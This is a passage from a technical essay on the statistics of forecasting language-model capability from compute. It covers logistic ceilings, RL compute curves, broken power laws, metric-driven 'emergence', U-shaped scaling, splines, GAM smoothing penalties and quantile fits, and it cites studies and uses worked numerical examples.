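The curve with a ceiling of 80% is within 0.6 points of all five scores, yet its forecast is almost 11 points too low. On a 500-question test, sampling error alone would hide a 0.6-point misfit. The wrong ceiling barely worsens the fit because the other parameters compensate, with the midpoint moving from 23.2 to 22.9 and the steepness rising from 1.6 to 1.7.

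The reason is clearest from the growth rate. Let u = y − f be the score above the floor. For a logistic curve,

(1/u) du/dz = k(1 − u/L)

The left side is the proportional growth of u per decade. It starts at k and falls in a straight line as u rises, reaching zero when u = L. Estimating the ceiling means extending that line to zero, which is a long extrapolation if all the scores are near the floor.

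Suppose the best model is a fraction q of the way up. Its growth rate should be 1 − q times the initial rate. If noise makes this ratio look 0.05 too high, the estimate of L will be too large by a factor of

q / (q − 0.05)

When the data reach only a tenth of the way up the curve, the estimated ceiling doubles. At a quarter of the way up, it is 25% too high, and at the midpoint 11%. The error shrinks gradually, but the ceiling is poorly determined until the data pass the midpoint. Before then, each tenfold increase in compute still raises scores by more than the last, so the scores show no slowdown.

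In the example, the sixth model is just past the midpoint. Refitting the curve with the 80% ceiling to include this model produces errors of up to 1.6 points, which would be noticeable on a test with several thousand questions.

Even then, the estimate assumes that the curve is symmetric. If the floor is 25% and the score rises fastest at 60%, a logistic curve must have its ceiling 35 points higher, at 95%. A Gompertz curve with the same floor and the same point of fastest growth would have a ceiling of 120%, which is impossible for a test score. With some other numbers, both ceilings could be possible.

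### Compute spent on reinforcement learning

Sigmoid curves (the general name for S-shaped ones) are also common in work on reinforcement learning (RL). In this later stage of training, a model attempts problems and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

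where R is the pass rate on held-out problems, R₀ is the pass rate before RL, A is the ceiling and C is the RL compute in GPU-hours. This is the Hill curve again. The points here are successive stages of one training run, whereas in the plots discussed so far each point was a separate model.

Khatri and colleagues' longest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted a sigmoid to the run between 1,500 and 50,000 hours, and the rest of the run followed the prediction closely. The sigmoid's ceiling was 64.5%, while a power law with a ceiling, fitted over the same range, put it at 100%. Starting the fits at 5,000 hours lowered the power law's ceiling to 74% but left the sigmoid's unchanged.

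This is good evidence for the sigmoid over the power law, but the forecast was easier than the doubling of compute suggests. The fitted midpoint was about 10,900 hours, and the curve had covered 93% of the distance to its ceiling by 50,000 hours and 98% by 100,000. Khatri and colleagues therefore estimated a ceiling that the model had nearly reached, which is much easier than predicting one from below the midpoint. Even in repeated runs of one recipe, the estimated ceiling varied by up to 1.5 points either way.

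In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pre-trained small language models on human chess games and then used RL to teach them chess puzzles. Most runs were too short to level off, so they provided little information about the ceiling. The researchers could fit the full sigmoid only to models with 20 million parameters, the smallest of the four sizes in their main RL experiments, and estimated that the larger models would need about ten times more RL compute per run. Among the ten 20-million-parameter runs, the estimated ceiling ranged from 12% to 47% and was higher for models with a lower pre-training loss.

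For the rest, they used a log-linear form, which approximates a short stretch of the sigmoid. The line's slope is small if that stretch is near the starting score or the ceiling, and largest if it is in the middle. A shallow slope could therefore mean that a model learns slowly or that it has nearly mastered the test.

Neither form has clearly forecast better than the other. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted both to two RL runs, and the two forms were often almost indistinguishable over the fitted range. When the runs continued to nearly twice the compute, the run trained only on maths stayed closer to the straight line, but the run trained on maths and code levelled off, so the straight line increasingly overpredicted its scores.

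### What RL does to a pre-training axis

Many capability plots count only pre-training compute. Two models built on the same base then have the same z, even if one has had far more RL and scores much higher. The difference in their scores appears as vertical scatter.

Adding the RL compute to the total may barely help. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours for RL, or 3.75% of its pre-training compute. Including it moves the model only 0.016 decades along the compute axis. A curve whose slope reflects the returns to pre-training would predict almost no gain from this, but RL can raise scores on reasoning tests substantially. An operation used for RL has a different effect from one used for pre-training, so total compute can't fully describe a model.

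The curve can also move over time. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, plotted the scores of thousands of fully trained models against the pre-training compute of their base models. They fitted a sigmoid to the upper edge of the scores, meaning the 98th percentile at a given compute, and it fit about as well as a more flexible spline. On four of six tests, a curve fitted to one period still worked for the next. On hard maths problems, the upper edge kept rising over time at the same pre-training compute. RL is a plausible cause, but its effect can't be separated from other training improvements in these data.

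Models with more pre-training may also get more RL. For Shen and colleagues' 20-million-parameter chess models, the best share of compute to use for RL rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. If developers follow a similar pattern, gains from RL will make a curve fitted against pre-training compute alone too steep, as better recipes do.

One solution is to fit a surface with separate terms for pre-training and RL compute. Shen and colleagues predict the score at a fixed amount of RL from the pre-training loss, then add a gain for each further tenfold increase in RL compute. Predicting the scores of larger models still requires extrapolation. When they left out all the runs with 680 million parameters and predicted those scores from the smaller models, the typical error was 4.8 percentage points.

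## Curves that change slope or direction

A straight line has one slope, and a logistic curve either always rises or always falls. Some measurements fit neither. They stay flat for a long time and then improve quickly, or get worse before they get better. Curves with breaks (places where the slope changes) can fit such data, but each break adds constants to estimate from a small number of models.

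### Straight lines joined at a break

The simplest version joins two straight lines at a log compute of t:

y = a + bz + δ · max(0, z − t)

The slope is b below t and b + δ above it. This form has four parameters, and each additional break adds two more, its position and its change in slope.

A line with a single break fits the eight invented scores best when the break is at about z = 22.1. It rises by 6.9 points per decade below the break and 23.0 above it. It accounts for 99.6% of the variation, compared with 96.5% for the unbroken line, and its largest error is 2.2 points instead of 7.1.

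The broken line's forecasts are worse, however. It predicts 100.9% at z = 25 and 123.9% at z = 26. The unbroken line predicted 95.0% and 113.8%, and the true values are 91.3% and 94.2%. With the break, the slow start no longer lowers the slope of the upper segment, so the line extends the steepest part of the curve into a region where the true curve is levelling off. A second break near the top would help, but then only one or two models would determine the final slope.

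### The smoothly broken power law

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, a paper for the 2023 ICLR machine-learning conference, borrowed a smoother form from astrophysics. With one break, it is

y = a + bC^(−c₀) · (1 + (C/d₁)^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁)

Here a is the limit that y approaches as compute grows, b sets the height of the curve and c₀ is the initial exponent. The other three constants describe the break:

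- d₁ is its position, the compute at which the slope changes.
- c₁ is the size of the change. The distance from a shrinks with exponent c₀ well below the break and c₀ + c₁ well above it.
- f₁ is its sharpness, and smaller values make the change more abrupt. (In the previous section, f was the floor.)

Far below d₁, the bracket is close to 1 and has almost no effect. Far above d₁, it is close to (C/d₁)^(−c₁), which adds c₁ to the exponent. The change of slope goes from 10% to 90% complete over about 1.9f₁ decades, which is about 0.2 decades if f₁ is 0.1 and nearly two if f₁ is 1.

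With no breaks, the formula is the ordinary power law with a floor, which has three parameters. Each break adds a bracketed factor with three constants of its own, so a curve with one break has six parameters and a curve with two has nine.

A positive c₁ makes the curve steeper and a negative one makes it shallower. If c₀ + c₁ is below zero, the curve reverses direction and moves away from its limit. Two breaks can therefore reproduce double descent, which *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) describes as a curve that falls, suddenly rises and then falls again as a power law.

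The logistic curve is a special case. Setting c₀ = 0 and c₁ = 1/f₁ gives

y = a + b / (1 + (C/d₁)^(1/f₁))

which is the Hill curve from the previous section, with a as the ceiling and b as minus the distance from floor to ceiling. A one-break law can therefore match the invented scores perfectly, but it needs six parameters for eight points.

Some researchers use "broken power law" for a different formula. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* fits the loss of models with up to 2.6 billion parameters, trained with up to about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, by

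L = a + bC^(−c) + eC^(−f)

This formula has five parameters. Like the earlier example of mixed training data, it adds two decreasing power laws, so its curve can only get shallower on a log-log plot of reducible loss. The bend is gradual. With that example's exponents, 0.3 and 0.1, the change of slope takes about 9.5 orders of magnitude to go from 10% to 90% complete. The formula suits a loss that slowly departs from a power law, but it can't describe a score that rises suddenly.

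### Extrapolation tests from 2022

With enough breaks, the law can follow any smooth curve, so a close fit is weak evidence for it. Caballero and colleagues therefore tested it on held-out points at larger scales. They compared it with four simpler forms: a plain power law, one with a floor, one that also allows for a slow start, and one with limits at both ends.

The broken law gave the best extrapolation on 69% of 72 image-classification tasks and 75% of 20 language tasks. The runners-up were best on 14% and 10%, respectively. But these tests fitted curves against training dataset size, not training compute.

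The broken law also failed badly in some tests. It did worse than a plain power law in five of six comparisons that used an image model called an MLP-Mixer and Caltech101, a collection of labelled photographs. In one of these, its predictions of the error rate were typically off by about 21%, compared with 9% for the power law.

The direct comparison on training compute tested the broken law against only one alternative, the power law with a slow start, on two tasks that both used ImageNet images. The broken law's typical error was 0.9% on one task and 0.54% on the other, compared with 1.5% and 0.57% for the alternative. The reported uncertainties overlap on both tasks, so this is weak evidence that the broken law is better on a compute axis. Caballero and colleagues also report an accurate extrapolation to more than 100,000 times the largest scale in the fit, which is possible only if there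 is no further sharp break in that range.

One suggested way to choose the number of breaks is to set aside the largest few points, fit the rest with different numbers of breaks, and keep the number that best predicts the points set aside. This requires more data than many studies have. For some tasks, seven sizes of GPT-3 were enough to predict the eighth, but for many others the scores were too noisy and the fit would have needed considerably more than seven model sizes.

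### Several inputs at once

Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, extend the broken law to several inputs that vary together, such as parameters, dataset size, training steps and learning rate. With parameters N and training tokens D, for example, a break occurs where

N^u · D^v = d

for some fitted u, v and d. Since C ≈ 6ND, the break falls at a fixed training compute only if u and v are equal. Otherwise its position depends on how the developer splits compute between model size and data, and models with different splits will break at different places on the same plot.

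The full formula adds terms for the limit that each input imposes on its own, for the score from random guessing, and for the harm from overfitting or a badly chosen learning rate. It extrapolated best on 14 of 23 image tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. The table gives typical errors on held-out points for four of the language tasks, where the broken law is the version with several inputs.

| Task | Chinchilla-type law | Broken law | Unified law |
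|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, Hoffmann's data | 1.7% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| LAMBADA, Hoffmann's data | 2.1% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| Common-sense tests, transformer | 4.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Common-sense tests, recurrent network | 5.2% | 27% | 1.2% |

(Transformers and recurrent networks are two kinds of language model. The percentages are log errors, which are close to ordinary percentage errors when small.)

The unified law and the broken law can approximate the same set of curves if both have enough breaks, so the difference in the table comes from the limits built into the unified law, not from flexibility. With the broken law, those limits have to be inferred from the data, and on the recurrent network they evidently weren't. None of these tests uses training compute as a single axis, but the fitted law gives a compute curve if one finds the best combination of inputs for each compute budget.

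### Choosing a form with seven points

A study from outside language modelling shows how hard it is to justify a break when data are scarce. In *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science*, Großmann, Grunert and Runge (2026) trained networks to predict how metals respond to light. They used seven dataset sizes, from 2,500 to 160,000 materials, and compared four functional forms by corrected AIC (AICc), a version of AIC for small samples in which lower values are better. The horizontal axis is dataset size, not compute.

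| Form | Parameters | AICc, network A | AICc, network B | AICc, network C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 2 | −36.2 | −34.9 | −39.9 |
| Power law with floor | 3 | −29.2 | −27.9 | −32.9 |
| Broken power law | 3 | −57.7 | −44.9 | −57.7 |
| Broken, adjustable height | 4 | −49.9 | −38.7 | −48.5 |

With seven points, the AICc penalty is 7 for two parameters, 14 for three and 28 for four. Adding a floor as a third parameter raised the score by exactly 7 for every network, the same as the added penalty, so the floor did not improve the fit. The full one-break law of Caballero and colleagues has six parameters, so with seven points the AICc formula divides by zero. Großmann and colleagues could test a broken law only because they used a simpler one, with no floor and the sharpness fixed at 1.

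The break looks real, since AICc improved by at least 10 for each network. The exponent rose from 0.15–0.18 to 0.38–0.42, with the break between 27,000 and 52,000 materials. The exponents above the break are less certain, because a sharpness of 1 spreads the change of slope over 1.9 decades, slightly more than the range of the data, and only two or three of the seven sizes lie above the break. For network A, the final exponent is 0.42, but the fitted slope at the largest size is only 0.35. The largest subset used almost all the training data, so the curve could not be tested on a larger one.

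The break appeared only in larger networks. With about 1 million parameters, the error followed a simple power law in dataset size. When Großmann and colleagues varied the number of parameters instead, a power law with a floor scored best for two of the three networks, and a law with a break scored slightly better for the third.

### Jumps that come from the metric

Sometimes a curve seems to break because of how the test is scored. An exact-match score gives credit only if every token is right. If an answer has k tokens and each is independently right with probability p, the expected score is p^k. The table shows the score for ten-token answers.

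| p | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match (%) | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 10.7 | 34.9 | 59.9 |

A rise in p from 0.80 to 0.95 lifts the score from 11% to 60%, whereas the larger rise from 0.50 to 0.70 barely changes it. On a test with 100 questions, a model with p = 0.50 has a 91% chance of getting none right, so a reader of the plot would conclude that it had no ability.

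Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that all-or-nothing metrics explain many "emergent" abilities, which seem absent in smaller models and appear suddenly in larger ones. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the emergent abilities they found reported were measured with one of two such metrics, exact match or multiple-choice grade. When they rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens, the jumps turned into steady improvement.

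One reply is that the all-or-nothing score may be what matters, since a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong and a program with one wrong line may not run. In that case, usefulness does jump, even though the underlying skill grew smoothly.

Another reply is that some jumps remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) plots scores against pre-training loss instead of compute. On some tasks, models stayed at chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even under smoother metrics. Small experiments also support this reply. When Caballero and colleagues trained a tiny transformer to add four-digit numbers, its test loss had two breaks during training. In the 2026 paper by Caballero and colleagues, neither loss nor error visibly improves for the first few hundred training steps on a puzzle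 called sparse parity. Loss gives partial credit, so exact-match scoring can't explain these delays. However, both examples are toy problems, and their curves are plotted against training steps.

The exact-match explanation is easy to check for a particular test. If the answers have a known length k and the errors are independent, the kth root of the score is p. A better check is to measure the probability that each model assigns to the correct answer. If the break disappears, it came from the metric; otherwise, the ability itself probably began improving at a different rate.

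### Inverse and U-shaped scaling

A curve can also change direction. *Inverse Scaling: When Bigger Isn't Better* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) reports on a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse. 11 tasks won prizes. In one, the instructions ask for a well-known saying with a different last word, and larger models are more likely to write the familiar ending.

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested Google's PaLM models on the 11 tasks. The largest, with 540 billion parameters, was trained with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times as much as any model in the contest. Four tasks still showed inverse scaling, but on six, scores fell and then rose, and on one they only rose. A fivefold increase in compute, or 0.7 orders of magnitude, was enough to change the conclusion for seven of the 11 tasks. These upturns should be treated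 with some caution, because PaLM came in only a few sizes and each upturn depends on one or two models. McKenzie and colleagues later reported U-shaped trends too, as well as some inverted-U trends, in which scores rose and then fell.

Wei and colleagues suggest that these tasks contain a distractor, an easier task that leads to the wrong answer. Medium-sized models learn the distractor, and only the largest learn to ignore it. A hypothetical two-choice test shows how this produces a U-shaped curve. Suppose the share of questions on which a model falls for the distractor rises along a logistic curve with its midpoint at z = 22. The share on which it has mastered the real task, and so ignores the distractor, rises along a second logistic curve with its midpoint at z = 24. Both curves have a steepness of 3, and the model guesses on questions where it does neither.

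| z | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (%) | 48 | 25 | 7 | 50 | 95 |

Both skills improve throughout, but the score falls by 41 points before it recovers. Anyone with data only up to z = 23 would see a steady decline.

Straight lines, power laws and logistic curves can't represent this pattern because they are monotone. The slope of a power law with a floor, for instance, is −αAC^(−α−1), which has the same sign at every level of compute. A fit with one of these forms can't be evidence against a reversal, because the form rules one out in advance. A straight line fitted to all five scores in the table rises by 12 points per decade of compute, even though the score fell over part of that range.

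Some reversals may be gradual. In the experiments behind the unified law, the sum of a falling and a rising power law described every reversal, including those caused by overfitting. With exponents of 0.1 and 0.2, the turn takes more than six orders of magnitude on the horizontal axis to go from 10% to 90% complete. But nobody has shown that reversals on a compute axis follow this formula, and the upturns on PaLM seem to have been much faster.

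### No warning before a sharp break

Fitting a form that allows a break still can't reveal a break at higher compute than the data covers. The three invented curves below share an initial exponent of 0.1. Two of them have a sharp break at z = 23, with f₁ = 0.05.

| Error rate | z = 21 | z = 22 | z = 22.5 | z = 23 | z = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls faster after the break (c₁ = 0.3) | 0.500 | 0.397 | 0.354 | 0.312 | 0.126 |
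| No break | 0.500 | 0.397 | 0.354 | 0.315 | 0.251 |
| Rises after the break (c₁ = −0.3) | 0.500 | 0.397 | 0.354 | 0.319 | 0.500 |

At z = 22.5, half a decade below the break, the broken and unbroken curves differ by about one part in a trillion. No test could measure this difference, even with more small models. A smoother break would show up earlier. With f₁ = 1 and c₁ = 0.3, the curve would already be 8% below the unbroken one at z = 22.5.

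Caballero and colleagues ran into this limit when they fitted performance on four-digit addition against dataset size. The break came at about 415 training examples. Although they averaged more than 1,000 training runs at each size, they could predict the rest of the curve only if the fit included sizes of at least 720. When they repeated this with noiseless simulated data, the fit still needed points at 415 or above. The unified law also extrapolates past a break only when some of the fitted points are close to the break.

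Once the data extend well past a sharp break, the points below it often don't improve the forecast. Caballero and colleagues suggest dropping them and fitting a simpler curve to the rest, which removes three parameters per break. If very few models lie above the break, the fit may still need the earlier points to estimate the constants that both sides share.

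## Splines and generalised additive models

The forms in the previous sections fix the general shape of the curve and leave only a few constants to estimate. A spline is much less constrained. It is a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces that meet at points called knots, and with enough pieces it can follow almost any smooth trend. A generalised additive model (GAM) usually consists of splines fitted with a penalty for bending, which keeps the curve nearly straight unless there is clear evidence of a bend in the data.

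### From a broken line to a smooth curve

The line with one break is already a simple spline. It is a weighted sum of three fixed functions of z, which are 1, z and max(0, z − t). Statisticians call these basis functions. With M of them, a spline is

f(z) = β₁b₁(z) + β₂b₂(z) + … + β_M b_M(z)

Here f is the fitted curve, not a floor. Once a spline's knots are fixed, ordinary least squares gives the best coefficients directly, whereas fitting a logistic curve with unknown limits requires a numerical search from a starting guess.

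The broken line has a corner because its slope jumps at the knot. Replacing max(0, z − t) with its cube removes the corner. The cube's value, slope and curvature are all zero at z = t, so the pieces on either side match in all three, and only the third derivative jumps. A cubic spline with K knots uses 1, z, z², z³ and one such cube per knot, so it has K + 4 coefficients.

Researchers usually choose the knots in advance. In *Restricted Cubic Splines*, a guide for medical researchers, Yang (2026) writes that knots usually go at fixed percentiles of the predictor, such as the 5th, 35th, 65th and 95th for four knots. This ensures that each piece of the curve has some data near it.

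### Straight ends

Cubic pieces are least reliable at the ends, where few data points constrain them. The natural cubic spline, also called the restricted cubic spline, is therefore a straight line below its first knot and above its last. Frank Harrell's R package rms offers this form, which R Documentation's *rmsOverview* describes as having "linear tail restrictions". For a spline with K knots, the restriction also reduces the number of coefficients from K + 3 to K − 1, not counting the constant term, according to the blog post *Yoga for modeling* (Live Free or Dichotomize, 2017).

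The number of knots limits how many times the curve can change the direction of its bend. The second derivative of a natural cubic spline consists of connected straight segments and is zero at the first and last knots. With three knots, only its value at the middle knot is free, so the curve can bend upwards or downwards but not both, and an S-shape needs at least four knots.

On the invented scores, a spline with knots at z = 21.35, 22.75 and 24.15 misses one score by 3.3 points. A spline with four knots at Yang's percentiles comes within 1.3 points of every score and accounts for 99.9% of the variation. The broken line has the same number of parameters, four, but its largest error is 2.2 points.

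Columbia Public Health's *Non-Linear Trends* describes restricted cubic splines as usually adequate for S-shaped curves and for trends that approach a floor or ceiling, but this is true only within the range of the data. Above its last knot, the four-knot spline rises without a ceiling at 18.9 points per decade, although the true curve has slowed to about 11 points per decade at z = 24.5.

A rule of thumb in Yang's *Restricted cubic splines* limits the number of non-linear parameters to between n/30 and n/20, where n is the number of observations. A four-knot spline has two such parameters, so it would need 40 to 60 models. The rule may be too strict for losses from a single model ladder, which are often less noisy than medical data, but it is a reasonable warning for benchmark scores from many developers.

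### Splines that can only rise

If more compute should never lower the score, an I-spline can build this into the fit. It is a sum of basis functions that never decrease, each with a weight of zero or more.

Each basis function is the running total, or integral, of a non-negative bump called an M-spline:

I_j(z) = ∫ M_j(v) dv, from the first knot up to z

The simplest M-spline is constant between two neighbouring knots and zero elsewhere. Its integral is a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 between those knots and then stays at 1. With knots at z = 21, 22, 23 and 24, the weights that reproduce the invented scores at those four points are the increases between them, 7.0, 20.4 and 25.4 points. Smoother M-splines give smoother ramps. If noise made a score fall from one knot to the next, matching it would require a negative weight, which the constraint rules out, so the fitted curve would be flat there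 instead.

The full curve is

g(z) = a₀ + Σ w_j I_j(z), with every w_j ≥ 0

Passing g through a logistic function also keeps the prediction between 0 and 100%. However, none of the ramps rises beyond the last knot, so the curve is flat there by construction, and that flat stretch is not an estimate of the ceiling. As with the other monotone forms, a close fit is not evidence against inverse scaling.

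### The GAM and its penalty

Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, replaced the straight-line terms of an ordinary regression with smooth curves estimated from the data. The model is additive because it fits a curve for each predictor and sums the curves to make a prediction. If training compute is the only predictor, the model has only one curve.

Their original method estimated the curve by fitting short straight lines to neighbouring points. Most current software uses a spline with a penalty, as El-Bachir and Davison (2018), in *Fast Automatic Smoothing for Generalized Additive Models*, describe. For ordinary scores, the fit minimises

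Σ (yᵢ − f(zᵢ))² + λ ∫ f″(z)² dz

The first term is the usual sum of squared residuals. In the second, f″ is the second derivative, which measures how sharply the curve bends, and λ sets how heavily the fit is penalised for bending. The researcher supplies more basis functions than the trend is likely to need and uses λ to control the flexibility, so the exact number and position of the knots matter much less than in an unpenalised spline. A variant called the P-spline replaces the integral with a penalty on differences between neighbouring coefficients. Gressani and Lambert (2020), in *Laplace approximation for fast Bayesian inference in generalized additive models*, prefer it partly because the penalty is easy to construct.

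A straight line has f″ = 0 everywhere, so its penalty is zero however steep it is. As λ grows, the fitted curve approaches the least-squares line.

Counting coefficients overstates the flexibility of a penalised curve, because the penalty holds some of them close to zero. Effective degrees of freedom measure how much flexibility remains. One way to calculate them is to raise each observed score by one point in turn, note how far its own fitted value moves, and add up these movements. The total is 2 for a straight line and equals the number of coefficients for an unpenalised spline.

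The four-knot spline is the sum of a straight line, a bend in one direction and an S-shaped bend. For the eight invented scores, a penalty of λ shrinks the first bend to 1/(1 + 1.03λ) of its unpenalised size and the S-shaped bend to 1/(1 + 9.0λ).

| λ | One-way bend kept | S-bend kept | Effective degrees of freedom | Largest error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 91% | 53% | 3.4 | 2.0 |
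| 1 | 49% | 10% | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 9% | 1% | 2.1 | 6.6 |
| No bending allowed | 0% | 0% | 2.0 | 7.1 |

As the smoothing penalty increases, the fitted curve loses an S-bend before it loses a bend in one direction, because an S-bend needs more curvature to change the scores by the same amount. A moderate penalty can therefore leave a curve that bends only slightly in one direction, even when the true trend starts slowly, speeds up and then slows again.

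A GAM's link function sets the scale on which the model is fitted. For the share of correct answers, this is usually the log-odds scale, where a straight line corresponds to a logistic curve. A heavy penalty then pulls the fit towards a logistic curve with limits of 0 and 100%. The meaning of a reported result of "no non-linearity" therefore depends on the scale used.

### How the data set λ

The residuals alone can't be used to choose λ, because they are always smallest with no penalty. Cross-validation leaves out one model, fits the curve to the rest, predicts the missing score and repeats this for every model. The best λ is the one with the smallest average squared error. Generalised cross-validation (GCV) approximates this from a single fit, by minimising

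n × (sum of squared residuals) / (n − effective degrees of freedom)²

Hastie and Tibshirani deliberately favoured a smoother curve than the one with the lowest cross-validation error, as long as this raised the error by less than 1%.

Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) instead treats the coefficients that produce bends as random draws from a normal distribution centred on zero. The penalty λ is then the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the bend coefficients, as *On the estimation of variance parameters in non-standard generalised linear mixed models* (2018) explains. REML chooses the variances that make the observed scores most probable, averaging over all possible bends. If noise alone could easily have produced the observed bends, REML makes λ very large.

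The two approaches can disagree in small samples. El-Bachir and Davison note that GCV can have several minima and can smooth far too much, while AIC tends to smooth too little. *Longitudinal Modeling of Age-Dependent Latent Traits* (Sørensen, Fjell and Walhovd, 2023) cites work by Simon Wood and others showing that likelihood methods such as REML overfit less than GCV. Wood's mgcv package implements the likelihood approach.

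### Why a straight result from few models is weak evidence

Since the penalty favours a straight line, a GAM needs evidence before it will bend, and a small dataset may not contain enough. The simplest case has one penalised bend. Let b be its unpenalised estimate and s the standard error of that estimate. If the amount of noise is known, REML gives a fitted bend of

b(1 − s²/b²) if |b| > s, and exactly zero otherwise

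REML removes any bend smaller than its standard error. It also shrinks larger bends, for example reducing one that is twice its standard error to three-quarters of its size.

Suppose real scores scatter around the true curve behind the invented scores with a standard deviation of 6.5 points. With eight models, the true S-bend then equals its standard error. If REML penalises only this bend, it returns no S-bend in 48% of repeated datasets, compared with 68% if the true trend had no S-bend. Finding no S-bend is therefore only weak evidence that the true trend lacks one, with a likelihood ratio of 1.4 to 1.

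With 32 models at the same eight levels of compute, the standard error halves. REML then misses the S-bend in 16% of datasets, and finding no bend favours its absence by about 4 to 1. A conventional test at the 5% level would detect the bend 17% of the time with eight models and 52% of the time with 32. These percentages are only illustrative, because real GAMs usually apply one λ to several bends and also estimate the noise. The general problem still applies to real GAMs, including the one researchers have fitted to the persuasion data discussed later.

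Choosing between two curved shapes is also difficult. Hastie and Tibshirani studied how age affected survival among 157 heart-transplant patients. The risk was roughly constant up to age 45 and then rose sharply in their smooth fit, but fell and then rose in a quadratic fit.

| Fit | −2 × log-likelihood | Degrees of freedom | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 894.8 | 1 | 896.8 |
| Quadratic | 886.2 | 2 | 890.2 |
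| Smooth | 884.7 | 2.95 | 890.6 |

Both curves fit clearly better than the straight line, but neither fit clearly better than the other. A plot of capability against compute often has fewer than 30 models, although its data may be less noisy than survival times.

A better report would therefore give the range of bends that the data allow as well as the effective degrees of freedom. If that range includes a logistic curve that levels off within the next order of magnitude of compute, a straight fit doesn't rule out an approaching ceiling. Confidence bands calculated as if the smoothing parameter λ were known can hide this, because once the fit is a straight line, they show uncertainty about its height and slope but not about whether the trend bends.

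### Random effects for model families

Models from one developer share data, methods and often an architecture, so their scores tend to lie on the same side of the overall trend. Treating five such models as five independent data points makes the uncertainty look too small. It can also produce a false bend in the fitted curve if one strong family supplies most of the models in the middle of the compute range.

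One remedy is to give each family its own offset:

score = f(z) + a(family) + noise

The offsets are random effects, meaning that the fit treats them as draws from a normal distribution and estimates that distribution's variance. Random effects use the same mathematics as the penalty. Sørensen and colleagues show that a GAM can be rewritten as a regression with random effects, where the straight-line part is unpenalised and the coefficients for the bends are random.

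Random effects pull the offsets of small families towards zero. If the curve f is already known, the fit keeps a share

mσ_a² / (mσ_a² + σ²)

of a family's average distance from it, where m is the number of models in the family, σ_a is the standard deviation of the family offsets and σ is that of the remaining noise. If the two standard deviations are equal, the fit keeps half the distance for a family with one model and 80% for a family with four. The model can also let slopes vary between families, but families of three to five models say little about their individual slopes.

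The standard version assumes that a family's offset is unrelated to its compute. This is often false in AI data because better recipes tend to come with more compute. The smooth curve is then too steep, like other curves fitted to pooled models. Fitting a separate fixed offset for every family avoids this by using only comparisons within families, but a family with one model then contributes nothing to the estimated trend.

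### A curve for the best models at each level of compute

The fits described so far estimate the average score at a given level of compute. Zhang and colleagues instead fitted the 98th percentile, because they wanted to know what a developer could achieve with a given pre-training budget after fine-tuning and other post-training.

Zhang and colleagues gave several reasons for using a high quantile instead of the highest score. A high quantile is closer to what a competent developer can reliably achieve than one lucky run is. It can also be checked, because about 98% of scores at each level of compute should lie on or below it. The maximum tends to rise as more people submit models, even if nobody's methods improve, and it can depend on a single odd result. One model built on the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 scored 83% on a set of reasoning tasks called BBH and 48% on hard maths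 problems, whereas the next-best models on the same base scored 36% and 8%. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the cause but mentioned overfitting to the benchmark and leaked questions as possibilities.

A quantile fit replaces squared error with pinball loss. If r is the observed score minus the curve, the loss is

0.98r when the score is above the curve, and 0.02|r| when it is below

A score 10 points above the curve adds 49 times as much to the loss as one 10 points below. The horizontal line that minimises this loss therefore has about 2% of the scores above it. Zhang and colleagues used a slightly smoothed version of this loss, which makes the calculation easier.

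Their main data came from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public collection of scores for open-weight models. They divided the models into four periods, with the first ending in June 2024 and the last covering January to March 2025, fitted each curve to one period and tested it on the next. They compared four estimators:

- The constant ignores compute and predicts the same quantile everywhere.
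- The binned version divides log compute into intervals and predicts a constant within each.
- The sigmoid is a rising logistic curve whose floor and ceiling are estimated from the data.
- The I-spline replaces the straight line inside a logistic function with a flexible rising curve.

The table gives averages over six benchmarks and three pairs of periods. Calibration error is the gap between the share of models on or below the curve and the intended 98%, averaged over intervals of compute.

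| Estimator | Pinball loss, same period | Pinball loss, next period | Calibration error, same period | Calibration error, next period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.00535 | 0.00623 | 4.12% | 3.60% |
| Binned | 0.00401 | 0.00500 | 1.66% | 2.81% |
| I-spline | 0.00400 | 0.00492 | 1.83% | 2.41% |
| Sigmoid | 0.00408 | 0.00493 | 1.84% | 2.21% |

Compute clearly helps prediction, since the constant's loss in the next period was 26% higher than the sigmoid's. The evidence for a particular curve shape is much weaker. The I-spline fitted its own period about 2% better than the sigmoid, but the two were nearly tied on the next period. Even the binned version, which jumps from one level to another, had a loss only 1.4% higher than the sigmoid's. The sigmoid is a sensible default because it is simpler and had the lowest calibration error in the next period, but these results don't show that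 the true boundary is logistic.

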